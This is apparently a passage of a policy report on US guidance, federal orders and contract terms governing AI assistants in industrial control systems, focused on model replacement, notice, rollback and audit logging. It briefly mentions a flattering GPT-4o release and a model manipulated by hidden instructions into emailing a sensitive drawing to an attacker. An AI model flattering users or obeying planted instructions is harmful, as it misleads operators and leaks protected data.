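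The agencies also want operators to know how many false alarms to expect for each true one. In a fictional business case, they set exact targets for a model that predicts generator failures, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but ask only that false alarms be "rare". A numerical target would be better. Suppose 10 of 1,000 machines will fail next month, and the model catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones. It will raise about 59 alarms, 9 of them real. If an update doubles the false-alarm rate to 10%, only 9 of 108 alarms will be real, and staff may well stop checking the alarms.

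The agencies recommend testing new AI systems in stages. The operator starts on dedicated test equipment, moves to a realistic copy of the plant that may include real controllers, and only then tries the system in production. The agencies also recommend that operators "continuously validate and verify" performance, but they do not call for repeating the stages when a supplier replaces the model. A utility could choose to repeat them for a model that runs on its own computers. To do so for a hosted assistant, it would need advance notice of the replacement and access to the new model before the switch.

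### Terms to demand from suppliers

Much of this depends on the supplier's cooperation, so the agencies list terms that operators should seek when they buy.

| Term | What it would do for the control-room assistant |
|---|---|
| Details of the AI features and where the supplier hosts the model | Shows whose model answers the questions and which company could change it |
| A software bill of materials, which lists the components of a program | Lets the utility check whether a newly found flaw affects the product |
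| Notice if the supplier finds that the AI can give improper advice or act wrongly | Lets the utility warn its staff or switch the assistant off |
| Rules on the use, storage and location of the utility's data | Can stop the supplier from training models on its fault records |
| The option to run on site or without a constant internet connection | Keeps the assistant working if the link fails, and may let the utility delay updates |
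| Operator control over switching AI features on and off | Lets the utility keep a new feature off until it has tested it |

None of these terms obliges a supplier to give notice before it replaces a model. The notice in the third row covers only faults the supplier has discovered, so it doesn't apply when the supplier believes the new model is better and has found no faults in it. For example, this term would not have required OpenAI to give notice when it released the overly flattering version of GPT-4o. A utility that wants to retest after each replacement has to add its own notice clause.

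### Zero trust for old controllers

Zero trust assumes that an attacker is already inside the network. An office can apply it by making each person and device prove its identity before opening a file. Many industrial controllers cannot do this, because their designers assumed only trusted people could reach them. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) notes that most industrial control networks run without authentication or encryption. Even an ordinary security scan can knock an old device offline. The guidance therefore says that applying office methods wholesale to industrial plants is "neither reasonable nor feasible".

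The guidance recommends "compensating controls", which put security checks around the controller. Suppose a supplier's engineer needs to change a setting on a thirty-year-old controller from her office. She first uses a password and a second proof of identity to log in to a jump host, a hardened computer that is the only entrance for remote users. The jump host lets her in only during an agreed maintenance window and records the session. A firewall allows only the jump host to contact that part of the plant. If her commands cross an outside telephone network, a gateway encrypts them.

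The controller still obeys any valid command that reaches it. Someone who gets into the building and plugs in a laptop may face no further check, so CISA also recommends physical locks and separate monitoring of the network. It warns that network barriers can fail too, because people misconfigure them or carry files across on a USB stick.

Some of the advice would seem lax for an office network. CISA insists on emergency "break-glass" accounts, which let staff bypass normal controls when safety is at stake, but the accounts must be short-lived and closely audited. For messages inside the plant, it often prefers digital signatures to full encryption because an expired certificate is then less likely to stop the machinery. The guidance also advises operators to replace old controllers over time with ones that can authenticate users and keep security logs.

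An operator could treat an AI agent like the visiting engineer and give it its own account, narrow permissions and a time limit. That would help if an attacker took over the agent, but not much if a model update were faulty. The updated model would use the same account and pass every check, because zero trust checks who is making a request and whether they are allowed to make it, not whether the request is wise.

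The guide's advice on change control is more useful here. It says that every change should have a formal review of its effects on engineering, safety, operations and maintenance, a manager's approval, and a full backup immediately before and after. For security software, CISA suggests a staging server that downloads updates and passes them into the plant, so that the software never connects directly to its vendor. The operator could then hold back a bad file, which CrowdStrike's customers could not do in July 2024. Neither measure covers the hosted assistant, whose model the supplier changes in its own data centre.

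### Why neither document binds private operators

Like the December guidance, the April guide is only advice. It is intended to support US government organisations and states that any organisation with operational technology "can apply" its recommendations. Neither document sets a deadline, requires a report or provides for a penalty.

Stronger wording alone would not have made the guidance binding on utilities, because CISA can issue compulsory directions only to federal agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), an order on security updates, sets out the legal basis. Section 3553 of title 44 of the US Code lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue binding directives to civilian executive branch agencies, and section 3554 requires them to comply. Section 3553 gives no such power over electric companies. A utility that let a language model operate its breakers might violate the mandatory grid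 rules or a contract, but departing from the guidance would not in itself be illegal. An injured customer might still cite the guidance in court as evidence of what a careful operator would have done.

### Orders that bind federal agencies

The Bureau of Reclamation, a civilian federal agency, runs hydroelectric dams. It can use the same kinds of controllers as a private power company, but it has to follow orders that don't apply to the company.

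One source of these orders is the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In January 2022 it issued the federal zero-trust strategy, memorandum M-22-09, which gave agencies until the end of September 2024 to meet goals such as stronger logins, complete device inventories and encrypted network traffic. These goals concern access to systems and data, so an agency could meet all of them without knowing that a supplier had replaced an AI model.

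In 2021, OMB had also ordered agencies to improve their logs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the deadline (Federal News Network, *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements*, 2026). On 22 May 2026, OMB replaced the order with memorandum M-26-14. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, OMB's director, Vought (2026), wrote that some of the old requirements, such as keeping vast quantities of data without a clear use, had not been feasible or cost-effective for most agencies.

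The new memorandum covers systems that agencies own or that others run for them, including operational technology, but exempts national security systems and certain military and intelligence systems. Its deadlines run from the publication of a technical guide, the Logging Reference Architecture, which CISA (2026) released on 20 August. Agencies' logging plans were therefore due on 18 November.

| Level | Deadline | Share of inventoried equipment with usable logs | How long agencies must keep logs |
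|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 December 2026 | 50% | 6 months |
| 2 | 16 February 2027 | 80% | 12 months |
| 3 | 6 July 2027 | 90% | 12 months, the first 3 ready to search |
| 4 | None | 95% | 12 months, the first 6 ready to search |

The early levels are undemanding. At level 1, the inventory has to include only 70% of a system's equipment, so an agency could pass with usable logs from 35% of it. The memorandum is also inconsistent. Under a separate list of minimum requirements, every agency must keep logs ready to search for six months, but the table places this requirement at level 4, the only level without a deadline.

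For AI, the content of the logs matters more. Agencies must be able to establish who did what on a system, which data they changed and who gained new privileges. If the Bureau ran the control-room assistant, its logs should show that the assistant's account had opened a procedure. But the minimum list does not include questions put to a model, its answers or its version, so an agency could comply and still be unable to reconstruct what its assistant had advised. Vought discusses AI mainly as something attackers use and as a tool for analysing logs.

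CISA's directive of 10 June 2026, BOD 26-04, concerns the speed of security fixes. Agencies must rank each known vulnerability by four factors:

- whether outsiders can reach the affected system from the internet
- whether CISA lists the flaw as one that attackers already use
- whether an attacker can automate the whole attack
- whether the attack gives partial or total control

According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the time limits for fixing flaws range from 3 to 60 days, and some low-risk flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. If the answers to all four questions are the worst possible, the agency has three days and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Agencies must meet these limits from 7 December 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability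 Management* (2026), calls them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the three-day limit assumes a fix exists.

The directive's three-day deadline is very short for a dam, and it conflicts with the April guide, which discourages patching industrial equipment outside planned maintenance windows unless the risk is unusually high. Taking a system off the internet can extend its deadline under the directive, so hardening the environment can also give operators more time for testing.

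The directive does not help with a replaced model. It applies to flaws listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and a model that has become worse at answering questions about transformers will not normally be listed there. The directive may even lead to some untested changes, because an agency must quickly install urgent fixes to the software around a model, and the deadlines do not depend on whether the assistant still answers correctly afterwards.

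### Who enforces the federal orders

OMB and CISA receive the logging plans, and agencies report what percentage of their systems has reached each level. CISA oversees the patching directive, and its earlier directives show what that oversight tends to involve. Under CISA's *BOD 19-02*, an agency that missed a deadline received a partly completed repair plan listing its overdue flaws and had three working days to finish it. CISA could also take the matter to the agency's senior managers. CISA's *BOD 22-01* added a yearly status report to the Secretary of Homeland Security, OMB and the National Cyber Director. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, BOD 22-01 did not penalise agencies for missing deadlines.

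These orders are therefore legally binding, but not quite backed by a penalty. An agency head who ignores one risks a difficult meeting and perhaps trouble over next year's budget. Private suppliers can face harsher consequences. BOD 26-04 binds a contractor only if its contract requires this, and CISA has told agencies to review their contracts for that purpose. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has made matching rules mandatory for those services by 7 December. A cloud company that breaks them could lose government customers.

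### The case for and against voluntary guidance

Industrial plants differ so much that a badly written rule could cause physical harm. Monthly security scans, for example, could shut down old controllers, though most legislators would think it prudent to require them. The science is also unsettled. CISA and ASD's ACSC observe that international AI standards mostly suit office systems, and the agencies leave open whether current tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for a plant. Guidance is easier to correct than a statute, and agencies from seven countries agreed on one text. Compulsion also does not guarantee compliance. Most agencies missed the deadline in OMB's 2021 logging order, and the White House then withdrew the order.

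On the other hand, a utility pays the full cost of a test rig and staff who can work without AI, while its customers bear most of the cost of a blackout, so it will tend to spend too little, however good the advice is. Advice to "demand" better terms also does little for small operators, which lack the leverage to get them. A legal requirement would give them the same terms as a large utility.

Voluntary guidance also produces no record of who follows it. The government's auditors could count the 20 agencies that missed the logging deadline because a deadline had been set. The December guidance is now a year old, but operators do not have to report on it, so the agencies that wrote it cannot reliably tell how many operators have cut the standing connections into their control networks.

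The arguments for flexibility are stronger for detailed technical rules than for basic outcomes. Nobody yet knows, for example, how to set a fixed limit on drift for every kind of plant. But a regulator could require that no outside AI system has a permanent connection to the control network, and that staff regularly practise working without AI, while leaving each operator to choose its equipment. Both rules would still protect the plant if a supplier replaced the model without telling anyone.

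## Supplier promises to the US government: attestation, defence certification and fraud suits

The US government buys enough software to get security promises from suppliers that a small water company could not. Since 2021 it has tried two ways of holding suppliers to those promises. The first was a signed statement about how a supplier builds its software, but the White House stopped requiring it in January 2026. The second was a certificate for defence contractors, many of whom would have needed an outside assessor. The Defense Department suspended the outside assessments in July 2026, four months before they were due to become widespread. Suppliers still make security promises in their contracts, and a company that lies about keeping them risks a fraud suit.

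### The secure-software attestation

In 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers, including several federal agencies, received the update through the supplier's usual channel, so they had no reason to refuse it. President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, which called for security standards for the software the government buys.

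OMB carried out the order through two memoranda, M-22-18 and M-23-16, which told agencies to obtain an attestation from a producer before using its software. Most suppliers used CISA's "Common Form", which the chief executive or an authorised deputy signed. The signer stated that the company:

- built the software in a protected environment, with strong logins and monitoring
- made a good-faith effort to keep its source code and outside components trustworthy
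- kept records of where the components came from
- searched for vulnerabilities with automated tools, and had a process for fixing them and for receiving reports from outsiders

These practices came from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a catalogue of ways to write safer software. The form used only some of the framework's practices. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Steve Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, objects to the form mainly for this reason.

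Agencies did little checking. They collected the forms and could ask for supporting documents, such as a list of the program's components. A supplier could also offer an independent assessor's report in place of its own signature. Otherwise the government relied mostly on the law that makes lying to a federal agency a crime. In January 2025, just before leaving office, Biden ordered officials to write the forms into the federal purchasing rules and told CISA to check a sample of them. The Trump administration soon dropped the plan for the purchasing rules, which many in the industry took as a sign that it disliked the form, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

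M-22-18 required an attestation for older software once it reached a major new version, and for products that change continuously, such as hosted services. One signature covered all later changes to a hosted product, as long as the supplier told its customers if a statement on the form stopped being true. Suppose a federal dam used the control-room assistant and the supplier replaced its model. If the supplier built the new model in the same protected environment, every statement on the form would still be true, even if the new model answered questions about switching procedures badly.

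In July 2024 NIST published more relevant advice in an AI supplement to the framework. The supplement recommends that developers decide in advance when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version. The Common Form, released four months earlier, did not cite the supplement.

### The withdrawal of January 2026

OMB's director, Russell Vought, rescinded both memoranda on 23 January 2026 with a third, M-26-05. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes his reasons. He called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also wrote that it kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and did not address the threat from insecure hardware.

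The new memorandum lets each agency decide what to ask of suppliers, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). An agency may keep using the Common Form, write its own or do without one. In *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster expects this to create more uncertainty for companies, which may now face different demands from different agencies.

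Some of the criticism came from the companies that had to sign. Lipner wrote that SAFECode had not found the attestation especially burdensome, and that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the framework's requirements. SAFECode's members are mostly large firms, so a ten-person company might well disagree. Vought's charge that the process was unproven has some merit, since nobody routinely compared the forms with what suppliers did. But the lack of checks is at least as good a reason to introduce them as to drop the attestation.

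### The Secure by Design pledge

In May 2024, CISA also launched a voluntary pledge for software companies called "Secure by Design". The term means that suppliers build security in before sale so that customers need not add it. The first 68 companies to sign promised to work towards seven goals over the following year, including expanding the use of two-step logins, reducing default passwords and giving customers better evidence of any intrusion into a product.

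The last of these would help an operator that needs audit logs. Another goal, getting more customers to install security patches, may have mixed effects for AI. Suppliers can most easily meet it with automatic updates, which give customers no time to test. None of the seven goals covers giving customers notice before a supplier replaces a model.

The pledge had one advantage over the attestation: signers were expected to make measurable progress in their products, which customers could sometimes see. But each company chose its own measures, and one that signed and did nothing would suffer little more than embarrassment. The attestation was narrower, but a supplier that refused to sign it could lose federal sales.

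### Certification for defence contractors

Defence contractors that handle "controlled unclassified information", such as technical drawings that are sensitive but not secret, have had to follow NIST's Special Publication 800-171 since 2017. For years the Department of Defense mostly relied on contractors' own assurances that they complied. In 2022 its inspector general examined ten research contractors and found all of them in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

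The Department of Defense's remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which added few new security rules and was mainly a way to check compliance with existing ones.

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary non-public contract information | 15 | The contractor | Every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or, in most cases, an accredited private assessor | Every three years |
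| 3 | The same, in programmes that attract the most capable attackers | 110 plus 24 more | A private assessor for the 110, then government assessors | Every three years |

A senior official of the company must also affirm each year, at every level, that the company still complies. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) gives the department's forecast that 35% of defence companies would need a private assessor at level 2 and only 2% could assess themselves at that level.

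The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that set up the scheme, bars a company from winning a contract that requires a CMMC status it does not hold. The department began adding the requirement to contracts on 10 November 2025, at first accepting self-assessments. Private assessments were to follow on 10 November 2026 and government assessments a year later, and the scheme was to cover all relevant contracts by 10 November 2028.

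### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the War Department (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended the second and later phases. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the programme imposed "prohibitive compliance costs" on small businesses and that there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline. Contracting officers had to remove the private-assessment requirement from open solicitations, and a task force had 60 days to review the whole programme.

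The programme had too few assessors. By late 2025 the department had approved 92 assessment organisations, but it had estimated in its rule that about 76,600 companies would eventually need an assessment. To assess each company every three years, each organisation would have had to complete about 278 assessments a year, or more than one every working day. The department could have issued waivers, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had warned that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme.

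The argument about cost is weaker. The department estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment at level 2, including $31,000 for the assessor. The Small Business Administration puts total costs as high as $594,000, but that includes new systems, staff and repairs. CSIS points out that contractors have had to provide most of that security since 2017. A company that can't afford the larger sum is probably struggling to meet the security rules themselves, which the suspension left in place.

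SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the review drew more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause. Davies said in September that the scheme should be more dynamic and depend less on assessments at a single point in time. That is a fair criticism of any three-year certificate, especially for software that changes every few weeks.

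Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that by late October the task force had set out several short- and medium-term steps, including clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security schemes and possibly a narrower restart of the second phase. *CMMC Pause*, by the security firm Hive Systems, stresses that the department had approved none of these. *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Florida assessment firm sued in December, arguing that the Pentagon had bypassed public rulemaking. The firm loses business from the pause, but its suit raises a serious question, because the department created the programme through a formal rule, after public comment, and halted much of it by memorandum.

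### When a change requires a new assessment

A CMMC certificate covers an "assessment scope", meaning the computers, people and services that handle or protect sensitive information. The department's guidance requires a new assessment after a significant change, which it defines as "architectural or boundary changes" to that scope. Two companies that sell compliance services agree on this rule. Summit 7's *What Triggers a New CMMC Certification?* gives a major expansion as one example of a significant change. Agile IT's *When is a New CMMC Assessment Needed?* says contractors can make as many operational changes as they like inside the boundary, including adding or removing equipment.

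The department wrote the rule with networks in mind. If a manufacturer of military generators lets its engineers ask a language model about controlled drawings, the rule would probably apply as follows.

| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer loads new weights on the same server | No, because the boundary stays where it was |
| It rewrites the model's instructions or loosens a filter | No |
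| It adds a second server inside the protected network | No, if it follows the existing security plan |
| It moves to a model in an outside company's data centre and sends the drawings there | Yes, because the information now leaves the assessed network |
| The outside company later replaces that model | No, if the data stays in the same place |

So a model update by itself would almost never require a new assessment. This is partly reasonable, because CMMC protects secrets, and a model that gives worse engineering advice may keep secrets just as well. But if the new model is easier to manipulate with hidden instructions and can send email, it could send a drawing to an attacker even though the network's boundary has not changed.

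The annual affirmation would not reveal this either. The official who signs it must say whether the environment has changed significantly since the last assessment, according to Secureframe, another compliance company. Under the department's definition, the official could truthfully say no even if the company had replaced its model five times that year.

The underlying requirements are stricter than the rule on reassessment. Revision 2 of SP 800-171, which the department still enforces, requires contractors to block network traffic unless they have a reason to allow it, and to switch off functions they do not need. They must keep audit logs that trace actions to individual users. They must also analyse the security effect of each system change before making it, and approve and log the change, so the generator manufacturer would have to do this for new model weights. However, the analysis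 concerns security, and an engineer could complete it without testing the model's answers about generators.

The catalogue largely omits rollback. It requires contractors to protect the confidentiality of their backups but does not require them to make backups. If the model runs in another company's data centre, the manufacturer may not know that there is a change to analyse. That company needs a federal cloud authorisation or its equivalent before it can hold the drawings, and the authorisation has its own rules about changes.

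### How a false statement becomes a fraud case

The False Claims Act dates from the Civil War, when suppliers sold the Union army bad goods. It lets the government recover money from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. Private citizens can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds.

Suppose a company supplies the control-room assistant to the Bureau of Reclamation for $50,000 a month. The contract obliges the company to test each new model on 3,000 agreed questions before the switch and to confirm in writing that it has done so. In March the company replaces the model, skips the test and signs the confirmation anyway. A case would go through these steps:

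1. The company sends an invoice. The statute punishes false claims for federal money, so a false statement that has no connection to a payment is not enough.
2. The Bureau or a whistleblower shows that the claim was false. The signed confirmation makes this easy. An invoice can also mislead by omission, if it describes the service but hides the breach of an important requirement.
3. They show that the company knew. Reckless disregard for the truth counts as knowledge, and so does deliberately avoiding it, but an honest mistake does not.
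4. They show that the falsehood was material, meaning that it could naturally influence the decision to pay. If the Bureau knew about the skipped test and went on paying, the company has a strong defence.
5. If a whistleblower brings the case, she files it under seal, so that the company does not see it at first. The Justice Department has at least 60 days to investigate, and often takes years, before it decides whether to take over.
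6. The company settles or goes to trial. If it loses, it owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, which was between about $14,000 and $28,600 at 2025 rates.

After six invoices, the Bureau would have paid $300,000. If a court found the untested service worthless, the company would owe $900,000 plus six penalties, or about $1 million. A court could instead find that the service was worth most of its price, which would make the loss much smaller. If the Justice Department took over the case, the whistleblower would receive 15% to 25% of the recovery.

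If the contract had not mentioned testing, the company would have committed no fraud by replacing the model without testing it or telling the Bureau. The fourth step also makes government policy relevant. A supplier accused of lying on a Common Form could now argue that a false answer could not have mattered much, because the White House considers the form burdensome and of no proven value. A defence contractor would find that argument harder to make, because the department said when it announced the suspension that its security rules remained in force.

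### Three settlements from 2025

| Defendant | Amount | What the government alleged | How the case began |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORSE Corp, a defence contractor | $4.6 million | It failed to implement all of the SP 800-171 requirements and left a badly wrong compliance score uncorrected | A whistleblower sued |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation, which contracts for the university's research | $875,000 | A laboratory ran without antivirus software, and the score it reported did not describe a real system | Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team sued |
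| Illumina, which makes DNA sequencers | $9.8 million | It sold agencies machines with vulnerable software and falsely stated that the software met security standards | A former manager sued |

Contractors score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110, where 110 means they meet every requirement. MORSE reported 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its true score was −142. MORSE did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. The original error could have been an honest mistake, but the eleven-month delay in correcting it after the consultant's report is much harder to explain.

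The Georgia Tech case comes closest to the problem of an outdated certification. According to the Justice Department, the score of 98 was for a "fictitious" environment covering the whole campus, but the contract required a score for the systems that held the defence information. A supplier that presented last year's test results as evidence for this year's model would be doing something similar, and could face the same kind of suit if it knew the model had changed.

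Illumina's case concerned a product in customers' laboratories, while the other two concerned contractors' own networks, so it is the most useful precedent for an agency that buys a badly secured AI system. The government did not need to show that anyone had hacked a sequencer. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* makes the same point about the other two settlements, that a false statement creates liability whether or not a breach follows. None of the three cases concerned an AI system. All three settled, so no court decided how the law applies to their facts.

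Several law firms expect more such cases because of the CMMC pause. Skadden's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) says the legal risk is greater now that self-assessment is the primary check, and Byte Back (2026) warns that a company's score could become "Exhibit A" in an investigation. The reasoning is sound, although law firms earn money from worried clients. An outside assessor would have caught some wrong scores before the company sent any invoices, and a contractor with a genuine certificate could have pointed to it as evidence of good faith.

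Fraud suits are a poor substitute for assessments, though. They depend on an insider who knows about the problem and is willing to risk a career over it. They are also slow. Georgia Tech's whistleblowers sued in 2022 and the case settled in September 2025, and a supplier could replace a hosted model many times in that period. The statute protects federal money, so a private utility that bought the same assistant with its own funds would have to sue for breach of contract or under state law.

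### Section 1513 and the Pentagon's AI

Congress has ordered the Defense Department to write security rules specifically for AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, became law on 18 December 2025. It covers AI systems that the department acquires, including their source code, weights and training data, and the software that developers use to evaluate whether a system is trustworthy. It is aimed at companies that develop, deploy, store or host such systems for the department.

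The framework must address insider threats, staff training, counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, tampering by adversaries, and the theft or accidental exposure of models. It must also cover continuous monitoring and incident reporting, and evaluate commercial monitoring tools. The rules should be strictest for the most capable models, which Congress wants protected similarly to national security systems, the government's most sensitive computers.

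Contractors will have to follow the framework only after the department amends its acquisition rules or takes "other similar action". Congress also told the department to build on existing schemes, including CMMC, as far as feasible. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) therefore predicted that the framework would become part of CMMC. That has looked doubtful since July, because the department has suspended the outside assessments that would have checked contractors' promises under CMMC.

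The only fixed deadline was for a progress update to Congress within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The framework must contain its own timetable, but the act sets no date for finishing the framework or changing the acquisition rules. Until the department changes those rules, section 1513 adds no duty to any supplier's contract. Even then, it would not apply to civilian agencies, for which the General Services Administration has drafted a separate AI clause.

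The section covers hardening well but is weak on most of the other three questions. Protection against theft and tampering will require suppliers to restrict access to the computers that hold the models. Monitoring and incident reports imply some kind of log, but the text does not require it to record prompts, answers or model versions, and does not mention rollback. Because the section concentrates on attackers, a supplier that replaced a model with a worse one over a secure connection would not obviously break any rule that Congress asked for. The Pentagon has considered a supplier's power over a deployed model, which was central to its dispute with Anthropic.

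The department could still write a rule on updates. The act covers both the weights and the software for evaluating them, so the framework could require suppliers to repeat the evaluation whenever the weights change. Suppliers could object that Congress also told the Secretary of Defense to weigh the security gained against the slowing of AI development. A lighter rule could require suppliers to give notice of each replacement and keep the old model available for a month. This would slow development very little and give the department time to run its own tests.

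## The General Services Administration's draft contract clause for AI

The Pentagon has yet to write its AI rules, but the General Services Administration (GSA) already has a contract clause that covers model updates. GSA negotiates contracts that agencies across the US government buy from. It published drafts of clause 552.239-7001 on 6 March and 17 June 2026. Under the second draft, suppliers would have to give 30 days' notice before replacing a language model. GSA issued the final version at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October.

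### From first draft to policy

GSA mainly wanted to stop suppliers from losing or misusing the government's data. It was also following a presidential order of July 2025 against "ideological biases" in the models that agencies buy, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. Model updates worried GSA too. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), it asked the public whether the June draft dealt with foreign control in cases "where changes to the LLM could covertly affect" the government's data or decisions. (LLM stands for large language model.)

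The March draft appeared soon after the government told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes. Suppliers immediately objected to its broad scope, its ban on foreign components and GSA's informal way of making rules, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). GSA rewrote the clause, received more than 75 comments over the summer and revised it again.

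The final version is a "class deviation", which changes an agency's purchasing rules without formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it stays in force until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a regulation after more public comment, for which GSA has set no date. Contracting officers, who sign and manage government contracts, could use it immediately and may add it to existing contracts. Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that GSA planned to include it in the 6 November update of the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalogue of approved suppliers. The clause binds any supplier whose contract contains it, but GSA could withdraw it with another memo.

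### The two drafts compared

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covers all kinds of AI. The June draft covers only language models, but its terms are more detailed. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) compares the June terms with the March ones.

| Term | 6 March | 17 June |
|---|---|---|
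| Scope | Contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | GSA contracts in which a language model processes government data |
| Exemptions | None | Models inside common commercial products, and incidental uses |
| Supplier staff's access to government data | Only where strictly necessary, with a log the government can see | Automated controls prevent it in normal operation |
| Other security controls | Separation from other customers' data, agreed storage locations, continuous monitoring | Adds encryption that keeps the data unreadable to staff |
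| Security incidents | Report within 72 hours, then daily; keep logs for 90 days | The same |
| Records | Summaries of the steps behind each answer, with sources and the choice of model | Still requires traceable steps; adds processing logs that leave out the data itself |
| Notice before a change | 30 days for a change of provider; wording on models unclear | 30 days before adding, replacing or materially changing a model or provider |
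| Notice after a harmful change | 7 days from identifying it | The same |
| Trying the new model | Reasonable effort to provide 30 days for major versions and 15 for minor ones, before the old model goes | A minimum period alongside the old model |
| Government testing | At any time, with undisclosed questions | The same, but the government must explain an adverse decision |
| Other companies in the supply chain | The contractor answers for all of them | Separate terms for four roles, or attestations |
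| Conflict with commercial terms | The clause prevails | The same |
| Remedies | Suspension, termination, shutdown costs without a limit | Adds written notice, a chance to fix the problem and a cap on costs |

Most of the June changes favoured suppliers, but the 30-day notice requirement for new models became clearer and stricter. The March draft had required notice of changes to "the requirements in paragraph (e)(1)", which covered listing the AI systems in use. GSA presumably meant changes to the list.

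The list of AI systems became less useful because suppliers could submit it later. The March version of the clause gave them 30 days after winning a contract to name their AI systems. The June version gave them 120 days after starting work, unless the contract set another date, so an agency could use a product for nearly four months before learning whose model it contained.

Law firms disagree about whether GSA kept a term in the March draft that barred a model from refusing requests on the basis of its supplier's own policies. Letson and colleagues list that ban among the terms that GSA kept in June, but Pullin and colleagues write that GSA removed it. Whether the ban remains would matter to an engineer whose question about disabling a protective relay is blocked by a filter against sabotage.

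### What GSA changed after the June comments

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell commercial products to the government, made the fullest set of objections in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It complained that suppliers would have to report every trivial breach within 72 hours, and the final clause covers only material violations. It also complained that no existing model could meet an absolute duty to "be truthful". The final clause requires suppliers to make "reasonable efforts" to build and configure the model to answer factually.

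In June, GSA left the cap on shutdown costs blank for each contracting officer to fill in, so bidders could not price the risk. The cap is now 25% of the affected order. GSA also limited the clause to contracts in which the government is buying AI. It does not normally cover contractors that only use a chatbot internally, which resolves the Coalition's complaint that these contractors' staff would have to log every use.

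*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir also objected to parts of the June draft. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely agreed. It dropped the four roles, and contractors now pass the clause down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

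This should help with a problem that PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, raised about open-weight models. Their developers may have no contract with the supplier, in which case the supplier has no agreement to which it can add the government's terms. A supplier running such a model on its own servers also controls when the model changes and can keep a copy of the old version.

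One revision is worse for suppliers because it lets the government suspend a model "at any time". The earlier drafts let it suspend a model until the supplier had dealt with "performance issues".

### Hardening, rollback and audit logs

The June draft would require the supplier to encrypt data, store it separately and limit staff access, which would make it harder for a thief or a curious employee to read a dam's fault records. But these terms do not limit what the model can access or change inside the agency, and the licence lets the government connect the model to government systems as necessary. If an agency connects its assistant to the breakers, that connection will remain even if the supplier meets every data-handling term.

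The draft clause is weaker on rollback. According to Letson and colleagues, each notice of a change must describe any "remediation or rollback actions". A supplier that had deleted the old model could presumably write that there were none. The draft also sets out how a supplier may discontinue a model after giving notice, so an agency would probably struggle to argue that its "irrevocable" licence to use the model for the length of the contract obliges the supplier to keep the original version running.

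Audit logging is the best covered of the three, although an agency would have to assemble the log itself. The supplier's processing log must not contain government data, which the June definition says includes questions and answers. The log could therefore show that the assistant answered an engineer at 10:14, but not the answer itself. Another term lets the agency get the conversation by requiring suppliers to let it export its interaction history. The March draft also required a record of "model routing decisions", meaning which model handled a request and why. Together, these records would show the bad answer and the model that gave it, provided the routing record included the exact version and not just a product name.

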